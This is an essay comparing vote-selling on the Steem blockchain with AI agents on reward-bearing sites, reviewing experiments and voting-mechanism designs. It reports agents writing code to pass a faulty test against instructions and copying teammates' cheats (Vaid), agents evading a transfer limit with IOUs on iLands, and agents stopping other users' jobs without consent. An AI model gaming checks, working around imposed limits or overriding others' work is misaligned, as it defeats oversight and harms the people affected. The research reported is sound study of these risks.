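The best period for comparing the two chains is from March 2020 to June 2021, before Hive rewrote its curation rewards. If vote-selling had fallen on only one chain then, the reward rules could not explain the difference. But the measurements from that period cover elections and activity, not sold votes. Palmer's counts of delegation bots came more than three years later and cover only Steem, so they can't show that Hive had fewer.

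The free downvotes that Steem users used against promoted posts in 2019 were still available when delegation bots controlled more than a third of all SP. A rule that lets people punish vote-selling therefore does little if few of them want to use it. The developer's account of the timing supports this, but it is one person's recollection, and other things changed too. *Last Thoughts & Stats* mentions that Steemauto and Steemvoter had shut down, so owners who wanted to earn something from their stake without reading posts had fewer alternatives to lending it.

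The people on the two chains also differed from the start. Ba, Dileo and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain*, found that social and economic ties between users played an important part in who moved to Hive. Groups of friends and business partners tended to make the same choice, so Hive's users were not a random sample of Steemit's. If Hive later had less vote-selling, that could be because people who disliked it had moved there together. The two currencies also had different prices, which affected how much people could earn from a vote.

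The rules also depend on the participants. Hive could stop paying curators for speed because its holders had elected witnesses willing to make that change. Steem's holders could have done the same, but by June 2020 nearly half of the voting weight apparently belonged to one owner, and many of the people who had campaigned for the 2019 changes had left.

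## AI agents where votes and rewards are at stake

Steem's bots followed scripts, and the people who ran them had decided to sell votes or seek curation rewards. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools and works out its own steps toward a goal, so it could in principle discover such schemes itself or refuse to take part in them.

In 2026, people could observe AI agents on several sites where rewards were at stake. X, formerly Twitter, paid people for posts. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and on iLands agents have to earn their running costs. Field reports from these sites describe real conditions but rarely show whether a person or an agent chose the behavior. Controlled experiments show this better, but their rewards are artificial.

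### Paid posting on X

On 15 January 2026, X cut off crypto apps, known as InfoFi, that rewarded people for posting on the site. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed them for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes his prediction that the site would improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

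One of the apps, Kaito, ranked users on leaderboards and rewarded them through a program called Yaps. After Bier's announcement, Kaito said it would close the program. Its founder, Yu Hu, said Kaito had spent a year trying stricter eligibility rules, higher thresholds, filters and different incentives, but low-quality content and spam had largely remained. Hu partly blamed rival projects, some of which had no thresholds. Smartsteem had a similar experience on Steem when it tried to sell votes only to approved authors.

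X could stop the payments in a day because it controls the interface that outside programs use. A comparable ban on Steem would have needed 17 witnesses to agree. X's *Developer Policy* forbids services from paying people for posts, likes, follows, reposts or replies, and its rules for automated accounts ban all automated likes. AI-written replies need X's approval in advance.

Some creators also gamed X's revenue-sharing program by asking for engagement or copying other people's posts. In July Bier announced that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, would lose their place in the program and might be suspended. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, also reports that Bier counted 1.5 million stolen posts in one cycle. Some people had added watermarks or introductions to other users' uploads,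 and X began crediting the paid views to the original uploader.

The following month X announced that it would end revenue sharing altogether. *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program* (Moon, 2026) gives 7 September as the last day, and Social Media Today reports that existing members had to apply again for the replacement program.

People set the goals in these cases. Crypto projects wanted attention, and account owners wanted money. Neither Bier nor Hu distinguished autonomous agents from people who paste in a chatbot's text, and copying a popular post takes no AI. Bier's prediction looks optimistic, because six months after the apps lost access, X spent 24 hours posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). Spammers evidently had other reasons to post, possibly including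 X's own payments.

By September X was offering rewards for AI agents while also fighting them. *X launches Grok Bot rewards program to showcase AI utility* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an invitation-only pilot that may pay creators when other people use their templates for Grok Bots, X's AI agents. The pilot treats use as a measure of usefulness, much as Steemit treated votes as a measure of quality, but X chooses who can take part.

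### Votes without money on Moltbook

Moltbook is modelled on Reddit, with posts, comments, upvotes and downvotes. Its agents collect karma, a reputation score, but no money. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the studies covered here. Its dataset contains 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days to 9 March 2026.

Most agents join Moltbook through OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. An owner who decides to join installs Moltbook as a skill, which is a text file of instructions. Every 30 minutes, the agent then downloads a checklist that Moltbook writes and hosts, and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

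Agents on Moltbook rarely voted. About 54% of posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes. Downvotes on posts equaled 0.6% of upvotes, while on Reddit they typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes. For most of the period, Moltbook's checklist for agents included commenting but not upvoting. A general request to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook added it to the checklist. The amount of voting therefore depended more on the wording of Moltbook's instructions than on what agents thought of the posts.

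Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the votes carry no information about quality. Their main evidence is that a post's upvotes barely correlate with its length (0.063) or with whether it contains a link (0.018). But length is a poor measure of quality, and a few posts with thousands of upvotes can hide a relationship that holds for the rest. Length also mattered a lot by another of their measures, as 17% of posts with ten words or fewer drew any response, compared with 85% of those with 500 words or more.

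A better reason for doubt is that the votes were so unevenly distributed. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had published four posts. No post in the dataset had more than 7,858 upvotes, so votes on four posts could account for at most about 31,000 of that karma. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the karma came from outside normal participation. Someone may have manipulated the votes, but a software fault or a decision by the site's operators could also have caused this.

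Other studies found that agents do respond to votes. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, while their posts drifted away from the personality in their profiles. If the upvotes caused this, agents will seek approval even when it earns them no money. But an owner who saw a post succeed could also have told the agent to write more, and popular posts attract replies, which give the agent more to respond to.

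The studies disagree about whether karma brings followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 and interprets it as trust in agents with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001. A few accounts with very high karma and few followers could produce that gap, so neither figure is good evidence about the typical agent.

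In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), average upvotes also grow more slowly than the size of a discussion, rising as its 0.78 power. A discussion ten times as large gets about six times the upvotes, compared with about ten times on Reddit. Agents may comment by default and vote only as an afterthought, but the same pattern would appear if most upvotes came early and comments kept arriving.

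Nobody has shown that Moltbook's agents formed voting rings or sold votes. They had little reason to, since karma bought nothing and Moltbook had no shared pool of money.

### Agents that have to earn on iLands

Agents need money to stay active on iLands, which the start-up PawLogic opened to the public in July 2026. Each agent has a balance of tokens, which it spends on thinking, writing and using tools. An agent that runs out goes dormant until somebody tops it up. Agents can earn by working for people or for each other. PawLogic says it left them to work out how to stay active.

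In September one recipient complained that at least six iLands agents had written to them within two days to offer freelance work. That month PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, said that 1,000 tokens cost about a dollar, new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000, and the average agent spends 230 a day. At that rate a new agent can run for two to six weeks without earning anything. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were dormant, and PawLogic was paying much of the running cost, so most agents had not yet faced much scarcity.

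Sending an unsolicited message uses a few of the sender's tokens but takes up the recipient's time, a loss the sender does not bear. But agents also contact strangers when they have nothing to earn. In December 2025, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 in AI Village, a public demonstration of AI agents, found the programmer Rob Pike's email address on GitHub and began preparing a thank-you message, according to its log, which appears on the developer Simon Willison's blog. The need for tokens may have encouraged the iLands messages, but the agents might have sent them anyway.

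PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) gives the clearest example of agents working around a rule. During a three-week trial, a group of agents that called itself Sanctuary pooled tokens to rescue members about to go dormant. When PawLogic introduced a daily limit on transfers, the group got around it by recording IOUs and settling them later.

PawLogic says it scripted none of this. However, it is promoting a product whose appeal depends on agents doing surprising things, and its announcement does not include the agents' instructions. Language models are trained on a lot of text about debts and mutual aid societies, so it is unsurprising that they would suggest IOUs. If PawLogic's account is right, the agents found a substitute for a blocked payment without anyone writing new code, which Steem's bots could not do.

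### How cheating spread between agents

The best experimental evidence concerns programming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on agents from six commercial models. The experiments covered 20,111 agents if each is counted again in every round it worked, but closer to 12,000 separate agents.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to write special code for particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. They cheated if they wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

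Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. Its agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence.

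From the second round, agents could read their teammates' code, labeled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the records came from live teammates. Agents were more likely to see a cheat on problems where cheating was easy, and they would be more likely to cheat on those problems anyway. When Vaid planted the records instead, a single accepted cheat still had a large effect. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 96% cheated with the planted cheat in view, compared with 44% without it. The corresponding figures were 86% and 9% for gpt-4.1, and 58% and 17% for gpt-5.6-terra.

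Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with an earlier pair of models, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's behavior in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

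Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy cheats. They may take an accepted label as permission, or they may find a method that works in a teammate's code. The evidence supports both. Agents copied the same cheat more often when it was marked as accepted in the record, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Yet most agents still copied a cheat that was marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

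The cheating partly carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on having the earlier exchange in context.

Warnings helped if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That number fell to 12 when one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 when there were two warnings. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

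Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and to 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while agents without one cheated 2% of the time.

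On a second problem, cheating did not spread. All 3,055 agents, a third of the total for the network experiment, followed the rule. Something about the problem must matter a great deal, perhaps how easy its faulty test was to fit. Two problems are too few to predict how far cheating would spread on others.

These experiments are good evidence that standard models can break a stated rule after seeing others do so, without special training or payment. They resemble Steem in that users there also learned from public records how to collect rewards, but the motives differ. Steem's honest voters gave up income while self-voters took a larger share of the pool. Vaid's agents earned nothing from acceptance and lost nothing when a teammate cheated.

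### Agents that serve different people

On Steem, many owners drew on one reward pool. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that share a limited resource while each works for a different person. They compared teams of these agents with one coordinator serving everyone, using 77 simulated situations and up to five models.

In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Each researcher's agent knew how important that researcher's own jobs were and could message the others. The measure was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result:

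| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not talk | 7% | 2% |

Greed explains little of this. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. No agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding an agent whose only role was to direct the others improved the results at every team size.

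Some agents did interfere with other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank them without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never. Sessions with such interference usually had better results overall, because somebody had to make those cuts. The users whose jobs were cut might still object, and a single score for the group, like the total payout on Steem, does not show who was made worse off.

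Results from the other environments also point to missing priorities. In one, four agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline, with too little capacity to test every fix. Teams delivered about 80% of the achievable value, and the coordinator delivered a little over 90%. When Paliskara and colleagues gave a team and its leader the priority order, and the leader dropped the last fix, the team reached 97%.

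In a simulated clinic, each urgent patient's agent had to find a place in a full calendar and rebook whoever it displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Stricter booking instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%. For most models, agents that could not message each other did at least as well as those that could, partly because all the agents could read the same patient notes.

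Another problem is that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave nine agents a choice between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. The agents had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices. If all nine chose the larger service, they completed six jobs, although eight were possible. If each agent had independently chosen it with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. In some cases all nine did choose the same service, each for a sensible reason.

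### How far the comparison with Steem holds

| Case | Who set the goal | What earned a reward | How people or agents gamed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steem's bid bots | The bots' owners | Votes, weighted by stake | Owners sold votes to authors |
| Paid-posting apps on X | Crypto projects and account owners | Posts | AI-written posts and spam replies |
| X's revenue sharing | Account owners | Views | Requests for replies, and copied posts |
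| Moltbook | The site, through its checklist | Upvotes and karma | No proven case, but some karma is unexplained |
| iLands | PawLogic | Paid work | IOUs got around a transfer limit |
| Vaid | The experimenter | Passing visible tests | Agents wrote code to fit a faulty test |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Simulated users | Nothing beyond each user's request | Some agents stopped other users' jobs |

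Only Vaid's experiments clearly show agents choosing to game a measure against their instructions. Bid bots that sold votes did what their owners wanted, and most of the accounts that flooded X presumably did too. Whether such a program is a script or a language model makes little difference, because the person running it wants the money either way.

Agents differ more from Steem's bots in how they adapt. When buyers began placing bluff bids on Steem, a developer called inertia had to write new code to handle them. Vaid's agents changed their behavior after reading one sentence, and all the agents that copied a cheat in the first experiment wrote their own version of it. But this adaptation has limits, since Moltbook's agents mostly ignored general advice and carried out the checklist.

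Some accounts on Moltbook may hardly have used a language model. The busiest account still active at the end of the study made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. It must have been sending prepared batches or running many copies at once.

Plausible text now takes much less effort to produce. Steem's self-voters could vote on their own one-word comments, but those comments revealed what they were doing. An agent can write ten different, reasonable-looking posts a day. The best method for finding Steem's posting bots relied on repeated templates, so it would probably miss many of these posts. Moltbook's agents published 148,897 posts on their busiest day, about 25 times the posts and comments that Steem recorded on one day in August 2026. However, 91% of Moltbook's authors never returned to comment on their own posts.

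Speed is a smaller difference, because Steem's scripts already voted within seconds of publication. On Moltbook, half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as a sign of automated responders. This could have happened without any individual agent reacting quickly. If 15,000 agents each check the feed every half hour, about eight check it every second, and one of them can easily comment soon after a post appears.

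Coordination without payment could be the hardest kind to detect. Analysts found Steem's vote-sellers largely by their payments, so their count missed rings that paid nothing. Vaid's agents spread a forbidden practice by reading each other's work, with no deal or payment to trace. Copies of one model might also favor the same posts because they judge alike, and on a ledger their votes would look like a voting ring even if the agents had never exchanged a message or agreed to anything.

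Agents that agree to form a ring may still have to take turns or share the proceeds to profit from it, and the experiments suggest that they are worse at splitting up roles than at making the same choice. Sanctuary's IOUs are a small piece of evidence that agents can manage such arrangements over time, but only PawLogic has described the IOUs.

None of these experiments includes a vote market, in which agents could vote honestly, vote for themselves, or sell or lend their votes while drawing on a shared pool. The nearest real-world example is ZeroOne AI Land, a site that offers AI agents votes on what happens to its land at $1 per unit. Its listing is not evidence that agents have bought any. The site also sells the votes itself, whereas on Steem voters sold them to authors.

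Vaid's results are a risky guide to how AI agents would act on Steem, because his agents had an explicit rule against cheating, while Steem's rules allowed self-votes and vote-selling. A model that refuses to break a rule might still sell votes if the rules permit it and its owner asks. Selling a vote can also mean taking money from somebody else, and a model that readily copies a teammate's cheat might behave differently then.

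## Designing reward mechanisms for AI agents

Gibbard's theorem implies that every worthwhile voting system can reward gaming, but a designer can still make gaming less profitable than it was on Steem. Most known remedies come from economics and blockchain voting. Their inventors designed them for human voters, and researchers have tested few of them on language models.

### Judges who profit from their own verdicts

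A self-vote on Steem paid four times as much as an average honest vote, and users could have evaded a ban on self-voting by opening a second account.

Random assignment avoids this problem without anyone needing to know who owns which account. Suppose the blockchain had chosen at random which posts each account voted on, and an owner with 1% of the voting stake had written 1% of the posts. About 1% of the owner's votes would have landed on their own posts, earning them 0.01% of the pool, or about 5 STEEM a day instead of 538. A voting ring with 10% of the stake and 10% of the posts would have sent itself 1% of the pool instead of 10%.

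Random assignment gives less protection against self-voting when one owner publishes a larger share of the posts. If one owner publishes half of all posts, half of that owner's votes land on their own work. Few people could have published at that rate on Steem, but AI agents can do it cheaply, so random assignment needs a fee or a limit on submissions.

Random assignment also gives judges no reason to read carefully. Peer prediction gives them one when nobody knows the right answer, by paying each judge according to how well their report matches or predicts other judges' reports. If everyone else reads carefully and reports honestly, each judge does best by doing the same.

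Judges can agree about things other than quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses the example of students who grade each other's essays. A student can make the effort to read an essay or just glance at its length. Suppose half of the essays are good, careful readers are right 80% of the time, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two careful readers agree on 68% of essays (0.8² + 0.2²). Two students who grade by length agree on all of them, so if agreement is rewarded, they earn more for less work.

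Some schemes subtract the amount of agreement expected by chance, so that students gain nothing by calling every essay good. Students who all grade by length are still rewarded, because length varies from essay to essay just as quality does. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme can't guarantee that judges earn the highest rewards when they all read honestly if it relies only on their reports and its designer doesn't know in advance how those reports should be distributed.

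*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that in a large class of schemes, honest judges never earn strictly more than judges who agree to swap the labels and call good essays bad.

Gao and colleagues prefer spot checks. Students grade essays, and a teacher grades a random sample of them. Students who graded an essay in the sample earn a prize for matching the teacher's grade, and everyone else gets a flat payment. If the teacher is always right, careful reading raises a student's chance of a match from 50% to 80%. With checks on a tenth of the essays, careful reading raises the student's expected payment by 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of the prize. If a student needs an expected gain of at least 1 to read carefully, a prize of 34 is enough, whatever the other students do.

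Adding peer prediction to the unchecked essays weakens the incentive to read. Suppose students grading those essays win the same prize for agreeing with a classmate, and all the classmates grade by length. Compared with grading by length, reading makes a student 30 percentage points more likely to win on checked essays and 50 points less likely on unchecked ones. Reading is then worth the effort only if the teacher checks more than 62.5% of the essays, however large the prize is.

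Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every applicable peer-prediction scheme they knew of. They had also used the flat-payment system in a large class for three years and report that it worked well.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested something similar for social media in a 2019 essay. In the design he describes in *Proof of Stake*, anyone can vote on a post, and a trusted panel may then rule on it. The chance of a ruling is small but grows with the number of votes. If the panel approves the post, upvoters earn a reward and downvoters pay a penalty, and if it rejects the post, the reverse happens.

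If the panel checks one post in twenty and the penalty is above 20 STEEM, someone who sells an upvote on a bad post for 1 STEEM loses money on average. Buterin concedes that this method only extends the reach of a panel people already trust.

Peer prediction has nevertheless done well with language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a small model predict another model's answer. The small model estimates the probability of the other answer before and after seeing the one being scored, and the score is the rise in the logarithm of that probability. If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. An answer that contains real information should improve the prediction.

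Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, using scores produced by a model with only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In other tests, such judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

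The theory behind the method covers a participant who deceives alone. Qiu and colleagues report only initial results on collusion, which they call a challenging problem that needs more research. Copies of one model might not need to collude, because they share habits of phrasing and reasoning that could help them predict each other's answers, true or not. Students grading essays can similarly agree by going by length instead of reading. A designer with a trustworthy judge, even one available only for a small sample, should therefore start with spot checks.

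A reward system can also check its judges against later results. Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes Butter, a system where traders bet on how well a project will do if it is funded. Butter settles the bets only after someone measures the project's results. Another system, MetaDAO, settles them right after the decision using a token's price, which a single large trader can skew when few others are trading. A blog post rarely has a later result to measure, so this approach suits grants better than writing.

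### Votes that owners can rent out

Steem's bid bots got most of their voting weight through delegation, but abolishing delegation would not have ended vote-selling, because stake owners could still have sold votes from their own accounts.

Locking up tokens does not stop renting either. Buterin points out that an attacker can borrow tokens against other assets, vote with the tokens and return them, without risking a loss if their price falls.

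Secret ballots make votes harder to sell, because a buyer wants evidence that the seller has delivered. On Steem, the ledger supplied it within seconds. MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, is open-source software for voting on Ethereum without leaving such evidence. Buterin proposed it in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. It works roughly like this:

1. Each voter registers a public key and keeps the matching private key.
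2. The voter encrypts a vote that only a coordinator can read, and posts it on the blockchain.
3. The voter can later send another vote that replaces the first one. The design has also let voters switch keys, which makes anything signed with the old key worthless.
4. After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts and counts the votes. The coordinator publishes the result with a mathematical proof that the count is correct, without revealing individual votes.

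A voter can show a buyer a vote for option A and later replace it with a vote for B. The buyer can't tell which one counted, so they can't be sure they got the vote they paid for.

The coordinator can't block votes or falsify the count, but can read every vote and could tell vote buyers which sellers kept their promises. The developers' *MACI v3 Design Proposal* calls this "quite a serious issue". It suggests keeping the decryption key divided among guardians with opposing interests, such as rival political parties, until voting closes.

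According to the same proposal, MACI doesn't stop people from selling their keys. A buyer can write a program that registers a voter and immediately switches the account to a key the buyer controls. The voter loses that vote but can register again for the next one. The developers suggest deriving each key from one lasting secret, so that anyone who sells a single vote gives away all their future votes too.

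When votes are weighted by stake, the totals can also reveal how individuals voted. *B-Privacy*, a 2026 paper by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has 1.2 units of voting weight while everyone else has exactly 1. If the published total for "no" ends in .2, Alice must have voted no. The researchers tested this idea on 3,844 past votes in 31 DAOs, which are organizations that make decisions by voting on a blockchain. Even if every ballot had been secret, the exact totals would have revealed at least one voter's choice in 81% of cases and everyone's choices in 29%.

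One proposed remedy for bribery is to add random noise to the published vote totals while still naming the true winner. In a simulation based on 2,503 votes, the noise made bribery 3.5 times as expensive on average. The model covers only yes-or-no questions.

Steem would have been harder to protect with secret ballots. If an account that directs about 54 STEEM with each vote promises to support an unknown post, the buyer can simply check whether the post's payout rises by that amount. Payments to curators would also show who had voted for what. A reward pool with secret ballots would therefore have to blur or delay its payouts, and probably stop paying curators for individual votes.

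AI agents could make secrecy even harder. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argued that voting systems remain open to vote buying if users can create their own keys on devices nobody else controls. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues then built a working prototype of a confidential vote-buying system, described in *DAO Decentralization* (2023). The prototype uses secure hardware to pay sellers only if they vote as directed.

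A person can promise to vote a certain way and then change their mind in private, but an AI agent is a program, so its owner could run it on similar hardware and prove to a buyer what it will do. A hosting company that holds the agent's key could also vote without the owner's knowledge. Buterin raises this problem for human voters and notes that secret ballots would make such votes undetectable. He sees only one solution, issuing keys in person, which would at best identify an agent's owner.

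### Weight by stake or by identity

Steem weighted votes by stake so that fake accounts would add no voting power, but large holders took most of the benefit. Quadratic voting is meant to limit the influence of wealth. Casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits, so a person with 100 credits can cast at most 10 votes on it.

Under quadratic voting, a person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but splitting the credits among 100 identities buys 100 votes. In general, splitting credits evenly among k identities multiplies the number of votes by √k. Under the linear curve, splitting a stake on Steem did not change its total voting weight. Buterin counts this resistance to splitting as the one major advantage of coin-weighted voting.

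*Quadratic Voting and Collusion* points out that real people can exploit the same formula. Suppose two friends have 100 credits each and care about different causes. Each can buy 10 votes for their own cause. If each friend instead splits their credits 50-50 between the two causes, each cause gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes.

Quadratic voting needs proof of personhood, a way to give each person exactly one identity. Buterin doubts that existing methods would still work if cheating paid well. People already use racks of phones to control many accounts, and others sell accounts in bulk. Passports would not solve this, because criminal groups forge them and hostile governments could issue millions of fake ones. Buterin would rather have people vouch for each other, with a panel to settle disputes.

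Even a perfect identity system would not prevent bribery. Buterin imagines a fund that pays an author a dollar for each supporter, and an attacker who pays 10,000 real people a cent each for their support. The attacker spends $100 and collects $10,000. Austgen and colleagues prove that in DAOs, the risk of large-scale bribery grows as voting power becomes more evenly spread.

Giving each AI agent one vote would be much worse than giving each person one, because an owner can start another copy of an agent whenever a vote is worth more than the cost of running the copy. A better rule is to tie every agent to an identified owner and give each owner a single allowance. Someone with 100 credits would then get 10 votes whether they ran one agent or 100. This rule would not prevent deals between owners, and it would not help when thousands of people independently use the same model and their agents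 all judge alike.

Event Horizon, a platform for voting in DAOs, has tried something close to one vote per agent. According to Colebrander and Nave, token holders lend it their votes for a return of about 15% a year, paid by an outside incentive program. It had issued 200 passes, each with one vote and an AI agent that can explain proposals or vote on the holder's behalf. The majority of those who take part decides how all the borrowed votes are cast, so if only 20 take part, 11 can control them all.

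Colebrander and Nave worry about fake identities, concentrated influence and whether the agents will represent their holders' wishes. The operators say they have safeguards against fake identities. AI agents on the platform can already vote with borrowed stake, but the platform has not produced evidence on how well they do it.

### Who pays for policing

Free downvotes made Steem's users more willing to punish abuse in 2019, but they also led to retaliation, and most people later stopped using them. A system that depends on volunteers to punish abuse becomes vulnerable when they tire of doing it.

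The alternative is to pay for judgment from common funds, which becomes expensive when agents write the posts. Steem recorded about 6,000 posts and comments on one day in August 2026. Checking 5% of them, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours. Checking at the same rate on Moltbook's busiest day would have taken about 620 hours. Buterin's rule of checking posts in proportion to their votes would help, since most of those posts and comments attract no votes and would earn nothing.

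AI judges would cost much less, but Qiu and colleagues' results suggest it is risky to rely on a small judge to police stronger models. People could check a sample of the AI judge's decisions, as in the spot-check system, with the judge in the student's place.

A panel also helps protect voters from retaliation. On Steem, every downvote showed which account cast it. If a system draws panel members at random and publishes only their joint decision, an angry author can't tell whom to attack. Anonymous downvotes would also protect voters, but people could sell them, as Steem Basic Income feared. Selling a downvote is much harder when the system decides who judges which post.

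Filing a complaint also needs to cost money, or one agent could file thousands. For disputes about identity, Buterin suggests that both sides put down a deposit before a panel hears the case. Deposits discourage frivolous complaints but also favor people who can afford to have money tied up.

What counts as an offense is still unsettled. Members of Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, argued about this in 2025 after somebody bought votes in a committee election. In the forum thread *DAO Discussion*, one participant asked, without having answers, who would trace the buyer, judge the evidence, and check a buyer's claim to have no connection with a candidate. Another post proposed treating bought votes like self-votes under the code of conduct, while acknowledging that people would find ways around a complete ban.

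### What a public record can reveal

Li and Palanisamy found Steem's vote-sellers by matching payments to votes, which works only if researchers can see the payments. Sellers can take payment elsewhere, and the prototype that Austgen and colleagues built hides who is taking part.

Votes alone are harder to interpret, because accounts that always vote alike may be colluding or may have independently reached the same view. In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Buterin compares the problem to price-fixing. If the competitive price could fall anywhere in a wide range, a shop that charges $8.75 could be part of a cartel or just have high costs.

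Austgen and colleagues treat voters who want the same outcomes as a single bloc, regardless of why they agree. They measure how concentrated power is with min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the largest bloc's share of the votes. If 100 accounts each hold 1% of the votes and act independently, the min-entropy is 6.6. If 40 of them always want the same thing, it falls to 1.3, whether they have made a deal, belong to one owner or run on the same model.

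This would be a useful warning sign for a site full of AI agents, but a poor basis for punishment. Analysts can't directly observe what voters want, so they have to infer it from past votes. A ring could avoid detection by occasionally voting differently, and honest voters who agree with each other would look guilty.

Secret ballots also make vote-selling harder to detect. If Steem had hidden its votes, buyers could not have checked them so easily, but Li and Palanisamy could not have either. Publishing votes after a delay helps researchers, but buyers can then wait to pay until they have seen the votes. A designer has to choose between secret and public votes, or give access to a trusted auditor, who could leak the records.

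### Who may change the rules

Owners who rented out their SP on Steem kept its full weight in witness elections. A simple precaution is to have different people set the rewards and the rules, so that those who profit from a loophole can't easily keep it open.

Buterin would go further and consult several groups before changing a blockchain's rules, including the main developers, coin holders, and users with verified identities. He would also give weight to the project's published plans and established customs. Coin votes are a useful check on the developers because fake accounts can't inflate them, but he thinks a change should never depend on them alone. Users who object can leave and copy the blockchain, as Hive's founders did.

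These checks can still leave power in few hands. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that people who made proposals received around 59 times more delegated votes, and concluded that the system looks decentralized but allows tight control. Requiring several groups to agree also slows decisions, and Steem took more than two years to respond to the effects of the linear curve.

Responding quickly to abuse matters more when agents can copy a successful trick from each other within minutes. X stopped paid-posting apps in a day because it controlled its own rules. One compromise is to let an operator suspend payments immediately but require broad approval for permanent changes. Agents that are paid from the reward pool should have no vote on suspensions or permanent changes, since their owners could otherwise use them to protect their income.

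### The case for open vote markets

Some people think this effort is misplaced. In *On Voting Bots*, yabapmatt argued that bid bots gave STEEM a practical use and investors a reason to hold it, and said people had recently invested well over $100,000 for that purpose. If the bots vanished, large holders could take the same share of the pool by other means. Bots at least let everyone else buy some of their influence. *On BidBots, altruism, and power* adds that without an open market, a black market would probably still exist.

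Several participants in the Arbitrum debate took a similar view. One post quoted the opinion that the organization was fighting "an unwinnable battle against unyielding market forces". Another participant wanted more competition between vote-sellers, with the profits going back to the organization.

The votes in that dispute came from LobbyFi, a marketplace where token holders sell their votes. It lists the available votes and their prices, and says it refuses to sell votes on proposals it considers harmful. According to CryptoSlate, LobbyFi called Arbitrum's existing system a "7-party plutocracy" and said it wanted to make voting more engaging. Breckenridge and colleagues report that LobbyFi controls 8 to 14% of the votes on major Arbitrum proposals.

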